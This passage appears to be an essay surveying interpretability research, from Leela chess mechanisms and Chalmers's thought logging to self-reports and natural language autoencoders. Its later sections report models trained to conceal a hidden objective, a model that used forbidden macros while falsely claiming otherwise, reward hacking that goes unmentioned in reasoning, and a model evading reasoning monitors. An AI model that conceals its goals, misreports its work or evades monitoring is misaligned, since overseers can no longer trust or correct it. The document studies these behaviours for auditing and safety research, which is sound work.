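Jenner and colleagues give a mechanical explanation of the same move. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the winning move became. The replacement had the largest effect at h4 in the middle layers, although no rook will land there until White's next turn, and at g6 in the late layers.

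The same pattern held across about 22,500 puzzles. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of White's next move was on average equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. One attention head often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

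These experiments on Leela's mechanism are evidence that it represents the later move and uses it. Without them, the explanation in terms of reasons would be a guess, since a network could also learn to sacrifice knights in positions that merely look right.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of their *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A system has a propositional attitude when it believes a proposition, wants it to be true, gives it a probability of 50%, or supposes it for the sake of argument.

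Many interpretability tools find concepts. Suppose a tool reports that the concepts "dog", "man" and "bite" are active in a language model. The model could be representing that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog. In either case, the model might take this to be true, aim to bring it about, or only suppose it. The same list of concepts therefore fits six different states, one for each combination of proposition and attitude.

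Chalmers points out that such differences matter for safety and fairness. A bank's AI system may represent that members of some group are often refused loans. This may be correct if it is a belief, but it is a serious problem for the bank if it is a goal.

The long-term challenge that Chalmers sets is *thought logging*, which means building a tool that records a system's most important attitudes as they change. Chalmers illustrates it with a queen move. For the knight move, a log might contain these entries:

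- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, with 90% confidence: moving the knight to g6 will lead to checkmate.
- Goal: move the knight to g6.
- Action: move the knight to g6.

*Reason logging* would add links between entries wherever an earlier one contributed substantially to a later one. Here, the first two entries would point to the third. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal processes responsible for each entry, such as the activations for h4 and the attention head that carries information back from there.

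No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and infinitely many similar claims. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

### What current methods could put in the log

To fill in such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal pattern represent one thing rather than another. Many philosophical theories appeal to *information* (the pattern occurs when the thing is present) or *use* (the pattern leads the system to act in ways that suit the thing). Chalmers reports that few people now expect either to be enough on its own.

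Probes are small classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations, which tests whether the activations contain information about that variable. In work that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read whether there was a black piece on a given square. They then altered the activations to indicate a white piece, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the position, because the experiment tests whether the network uses the information as well as whether it contains it.

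But each probe detects only the proposition someone trained it for. Later work reduced this problem by training separate probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can read out that Greg lives in Italy, even if nobody trained a probe for that sentence. Training a probe also requires cases where the researchers already know the truth, and it is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

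A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, doesn't need a list of propositions in advance. The largest one in a study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the bridge came up constantly in the model's output. Chalmers finds the method impressive for identifying concepts and thinks it could support a running log of them. However, the method doesn't show how concepts combine into propositions, and it isn't clear that it can identify attitudes.

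A *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, already consists of sentences and can include goals and probabilities. In the best case, it would be a thought log written by the model itself. Chalmers doubts this approach mainly because these texts are often inaccurate and probably leave out important attitudes. They also offer little help with systems that don't reason this way, such as Leela's network.

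### Does a list of parts leave out the reasons?

The case for going beyond concepts rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A reason explanation states which propositions a system takes to be true, which ones it aims at, and that these attitudes led to the output.
2. A list of parts states only which concept each part stands for and which parts are active.
3. The same active concepts fit different propositions, and the same proposition fits different attitudes.
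4. Therefore, a list of parts doesn't determine a system's reasons.

The first premise is mostly a definition, but its last clause is important. The finance minister may believe that her tax will reduce obesity, and may want it to, without this being why she introduced it. A complete record of her beliefs and desires would not identify her reason unless it also showed which of them led to the decision.

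The second premise has exceptions. Chalmers mentions a feature that seems to stand for the whole proposition that some piece of code is unsafe, and allows that others might stand for attitudes such as uncertainty. But there can't be a separate feature for every proposition. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, we can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences like "dog bites man", about three times the number of features in that sparse autoencoder.

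The third premise is true of concepts by themselves, since we can't work out who bit whom from "dog", "man" and "bite" alone. But a full description of a mechanism also covers how its parts interact, and we may be able to work out who bit whom from that, much as we can work out where Greg lives with the extra probe. So the argument works against a list of parts but not against mechanistic explanation in general. Chalmers would agree, since the programme depends on our being able, in principle, to work out a system's attitudes from its computations, facts about its surroundings and a good enough theory of content.

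### Do models have beliefs and goals at all?

Some philosophers hold that only something with a mind, or with consciousness, can have beliefs. Chalmers responds with a less demanding notion, "generalized" attitudes. We can say, without attributing a mind to a thermostat, that it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. Researchers could log attitudes of this kind and leave open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

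*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories on which a system has beliefs if it is disposed to act in certain ways, or if we can explain its behaviour better by ascribing beliefs to it. It concludes that on all viable theories of these kinds, language agents (systems that use a language model to decide what to do) have beliefs and desires. It also notes that on Eric Schwitzgebel's view, an AI would need conscious experience to clearly count as a believer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that there is no generally accepted theory of belief, and models an AI's beliefs as a diagram of causes and effects.

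The thinner notion of belief seems adequate for explaining outputs, but we have to check which of the usual consequences of belief still follow. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person with that belief probably would. A thought-log entry reading "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would therefore be a poor guide to what this model does next.

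### Does the content lie inside the model?

According to a popular view called *externalism*, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like someone on Earth but would mean that liquid by "water".

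Something similar can happen with ordinary models. Suppose two banks use identical networks, but one enters incomes in dollars and the other in euros. The same activation would stand for an income above $50,000 at one bank and above €50,000 at the other, and nobody could tell which by examining the weights.

Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or restricting the log to *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal state. For the banks, the narrow content would be roughly "the number in the income field is above 50,000". For water, it might be "the clear liquid around here". Narrow content is often enough to predict an output, but an applicant who wants to know whether the bank has misread her income needs the wider content too.

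*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that finding the vehicle also reveals what it represents. What determines the content is still an open question, and Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help answer it.

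### Are reasons only a useful summary?

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we trace the electricity through the machine. From the *design stance*, we follow its program and assume that it works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer will make the most rational move, given its goals and information. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for an opponent to predict from the physical or design stance.

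Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because we get the same predictions whatever we call its states. For him, choosing a stance is a practical matter. A sceptic might conclude that reasons are just a convenient summary of mechanisms, and that researchers who understand the mechanisms don't need the reasons.

Chalmers concedes that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict better, and might in principle cover everything a system does. But people may be unable to follow it, and it may miss generalisations. For instance, two chess networks with completely different circuits will both tend to play a checkmate they have found, because both aim to win. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that different descriptions of a network can suit different purposes, and that none is the only correct one.

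Leela provides a hard test for reason explanations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network prefers the winning move at some intermediate layer but finally chooses another. They also compared the positions that would follow from the two moves. In 97.0% of cases, the network itself gave White or Black, whoever was to move, a better chance of winning after the correct move. If we predicted Leela's choices from its goal of winning and these estimates, we would nearly always be wrong. (The network makes the estimates only when someone gives it the later positions, so they may play no part in the original choice.)

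Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's look-ahead works normally in these puzzles. But its late layers increasingly favour safe play over aggression, and 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, Leela found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

We could rescue the reason explanation by adding a second aim, such as staying safe. But if we can add an aim whenever a prediction fails, reason explanations will fit any behaviour. Here the experiment independently supports the extra aim, because changing the preference changed the moves. I think this is the best answer to the sceptic. Reasons inferred from behaviour alone may only summarise it, but a claim about which aim prevails inside the network can turn out to be false.

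### Searching for a hidden objective

A model's objective is harder to discover if the model has learned to hide it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could uncover such an objective. One team trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. Other teams, who were not told the objective, then investigated the model.

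The objective was to please a *reward model*, a model that scores another model's replies during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the model being trained first read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

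The investigators' methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and analysing its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, several teams identified the objective and the specific biases but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

One failure is weak evidence about the value of the data, because teams also differ in skill. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated it many times with AI investigators. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigators,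 so they may succeed less often in other cases.

The contributions of the internals and the data were hard to tell apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier AI investigators could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that trained interpretability tools generally do not yet reveal much more than a search of their own training data would.

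In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments, sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help investigators. The autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. Investigators who could search only the early training data did better than those who could search all of it. They looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, while the others spent most of their time on the later stages of training. But investigators with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, found the root cause without any training data. Investigators can therefore recover this objective from a model's internals, even though the original teams relied on the data.

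An investigation counted as successful if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases. In Chalmers's terms, this knowledge is a belief and not yet a goal. Training could have produced 47 separate habits and a belief about reward models without the belief influencing the habits. One way to test this is to check whether the model also exploits the five biases it read about but never practised exploiting. If it does, the belief is probably one of its reasons.

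In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested AI investigators on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Investigators who could only chat with a model identified its behaviour within ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders made little difference.

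Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For those with the weaker training against confessing, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour instead. *Pando* (2026) adds that investigators can often get hidden information out of a model just by prompting it, so a successful audit doesn't by itself show that examining the internals helped.

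Objectives that arise by accident probably have no document describing them, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers did find one natural example, Leela's preference for safe play, by studying the network's internals. But they had puzzles with known solutions, so they could see exactly where the network abandoned the winning move. Investigators who suspect that a language model has a hidden goal rarely have known answers to compare against.

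## Models that describe their own workings

An investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden goal could also ask the model. Language models readily produce *self-reports*, statements about how they reached an output or what is going on inside them. A self-report is informative if the reader learns something true about the model from it that she could not have guessed from the prompt and the answer alone.

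Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with the words "Hint: B", and the model answers B. It may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen B anyway. If each happens half the time, a reader who tries to predict what the model would do without the hint will be right about half the time. If she has a true report that the model would otherwise have answered C, she can predict its answer correctly. A sound argument for B doesn't help her, because the model could have produced it in either case. The argument is a trivial explanation, since it rules out nothing about the model.

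We can test a self-report by showing two groups of readers the prompt and the answer, giving only one group the self-report, and asking both to predict the result of an experiment on the model. The self-report passes if the group that has it predicts better.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a self-report by Claude 3.5 Haiku with what happened inside the model. They asked it to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

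The researchers traced which internal features had led to the answer, and found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

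The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be quite rough, because anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer, and neither path carries a one. (The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, which is also one of the remainders that Llama's addition module combines.)

The tracing method captures only part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying step. But an intervention supports the account of the last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the correct year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

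Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying. It learned to add because training favoured correct answers, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. Carrying is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't seem to be how Claude adds them, and anyone who learned addition at school could have guessed Claude's explanation. Anthropic points out that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

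### Training a model on the right answers

Models may explain themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried training them on three kinds of question. They used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers, then trained a model, the *explainer*, to give those answers in words.

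1. What does an internal feature respond to? If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features with descriptions.
2. What happens if we replace some of the model's activations? A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers overwrote some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the output changed, for example to "Italy".
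3. What happens if we remove part of the input? Here the researchers added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and ran the model with and without them.

For the second and third kinds of question, the model under study was Qwen3-8B. An explainer got full credit only if it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
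|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen reported that the hint made a difference only 8.6% of the time, although the hint made a difference in about half of the cases. Its self-reports would therefore have misled a reader who took them literally.

The trained Llama is a measure of how well an informed outsider can guess, because it learned from the same experiments on Qwen and answered the same questions. Qwen beat it by 25 percentage points on the hints, so the trained self-reports seem to contain information that an outsider could not easily guess.

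Qwen may not need insight into its own processing to do this, though. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, while Llama has to predict which mistakes another model would make. The report is informative either way, but part of the advantage could come from having the same knowledge and tendencies as the model, rather than from access to how the hint affected the answer.

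For the first kind of question, Li and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B. They trained explainers on some of its features and tested them on others. Another language model rated how closely each description matched the one in the collection, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama scored 76 when it explained its own features, and Qwen scored 70 when it explained Llama's. Llama without this training scored 40. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59.

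Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 64. Its score rose to 74 when the researchers trained a translation from the small model's activations to the large one's. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from the unfamiliar format. Two close relatives of the small model, an earlier version and one trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. A model can therefore explain a different model, as long as their activations are similar enough. Li and colleagues found that this similarity predicts how well an explainer does.

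Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on four measures, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

All of these explainers describe the original model, whose weights stay fixed, rather than the model they become after training. They also inherit the faults of the methods that supplied the answers. Some of the supposedly correct descriptions were poor, so the trained Llama's descriptions were slightly better at predicting when a feature would be active. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

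### Turning activations into text and back

Training on correct answers works only for questions that researchers can already answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which helped AI investigators uncover a model's hidden objective, don't have this restriction. The method uses three copies of a language model. One copy, the target, stays fixed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the other two as follows:

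1. The target reads a passage, and a program records its activations at one point in the text, in a middle or late layer.
2. The *verbalizer* receives these activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of them, typically four or five short paragraphs.
3. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and estimates the original activations from it.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the estimate and the original. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. It also adjusts the verbalizer, by reinforcement learning, so that it writes more descriptions that lead to small errors.

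An ordinary copy of the target has never received activations in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense about them. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to reconstruct the activations from the summaries.

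They then measure how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations)

The score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean and 1 if it reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suppose guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA lowers it to 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. NLAs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after training on the summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the full procedure. The rebuilt activations therefore lack at least a fifth of the variation.

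### Editing the description

If a description captures what the model represents, we should be able to work out how to change the model's behaviour by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit.

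The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the target's activations at that point. When they made the change large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and it produced some strange lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

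This doesn't prove much about planning, since adding anything to do with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is better in this respect. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations accordingly at a single point in the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, while random changes to the activations had less effect.

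The edit replaced only the words about reward, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word that the researchers had inserted. The result suggests that the model took even numbers to be rewarded and that this led to its answer, which would be a simple reason explanation. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

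### Does accurate reconstruction make the text true?

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" wherever it should have written "rabbit", and the reconstructor had learned to read "mouse" as "rabbit". The rebuilt activations would be just as accurate as before, but human readers would misunderstand the description. The same is true of any reversible code. If V(h) is the verbalizer's description of the activations h, R is the reconstructor, c puts a text into code and c⁻¹ decodes it, then

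R(c⁻¹(c(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction error is therefore the same whether the description is in plain English or in code. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar weakness, because a flexible enough map can produce a perfect match by itself.

In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial style have prevented this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough further training, the text would probably become garbled anyway.

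To test for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the information can't depend much on exact wording or order. This doesn't rule out a code that swaps meanings, such as using "mouse" to mean "rabbit", because the swap could survive these changes. The editing experiments are better evidence against such a code. Writing "mouse" into the description made the model write about mice, which wouldn't have happened if "mouse" had meant "rabbit" to the reconstructor.

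A description in ordinary English can still be false. The one for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors can help reconstruction, because the name of a Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened most without the true claims, less without false but related ones, and least without unrelated ones. These are average effects, too noisy to show whether any particular claim is true.

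NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking might be less reliable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post about versions of the tool for the open models Gemma and Llama, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask other researchers to develop reliable tests that NLAs can't easily game.

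A true description can also fail the test for self-reports. One way to rebuild activations is to quote the prompt that produced them, and NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences. A reader who already has the prompt learns nothing from these quotes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs on five tasks, and performance on all of them improved with training. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on every task, so these results don't show that the descriptions add anything to the prompt.

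### What investigators learned from NLAs

Some of the case studies pass the test more convincingly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English without their answers, and they found such examples when they searched it.

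In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A reader of the conversation couldn't tell how it had arrived at 491. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this account.

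The results on hidden objectives are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with NLAs but no training data identified the objective between 12% and 15% of the time. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had knowledge of the invented Oxford study. When it received activations about chocolate in a recipe, it might have drawn the connection with reward models from that knowledge instead of from the activations.

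One result counts against this explanation. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned the model's odd habits but not reward models. If the verbalizer were adding what it remembered, we would expect it to mention reward models for both layers. In any case, the verbalizer's knowledge is some evidence that the model knew about the biases, which was all the investigators had to show.

NLAs also suggest that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, though the model never voiced it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

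Nobody can directly observe what the model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect suspicion. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. The measure rose when they shifted the model's activations in the direction associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted them in the opposite direction.

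The percentages are still useful only for comparisons. A conversation counts as suspicious if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen words in the model's response refers to a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method detected suspicion less often than reading the response did, apparently because the 50 words tended to miss the passage where the model expressed suspicion.

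NLAs also take too much computation to use everywhere, since they generate about 500 words or parts of words for each point in a text. They describe only what the activations contain at that point. An NLA might reveal that Claude represents a sum near 92, but it couldn't show how Claude combines this approximate sum with the last digit.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less effort, but models can leave things out of it. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small reusable pieces of code), but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model didn't mention in anything it wrote.

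Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

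Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the beginning, and that their number grew by the same 26%. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the evidence is only one pair of runs. At the end of the first run, the model's reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so monitoring the reasoning would have been worthwhile.

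Google now tries to protect written reasoning as a source of information. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company considers monitoring this reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and avoids using the monitors' results as a training signal. This may not be enough, since other parts of training can also affect what a model writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

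According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade monitoring when it has an incentive to, although it then does worse on hard tasks. The drop in performance makes sense if hard tasks require the model to write out its steps. It could hide how it adds 36 and 59 much more easily, since it can do that without writing any steps.
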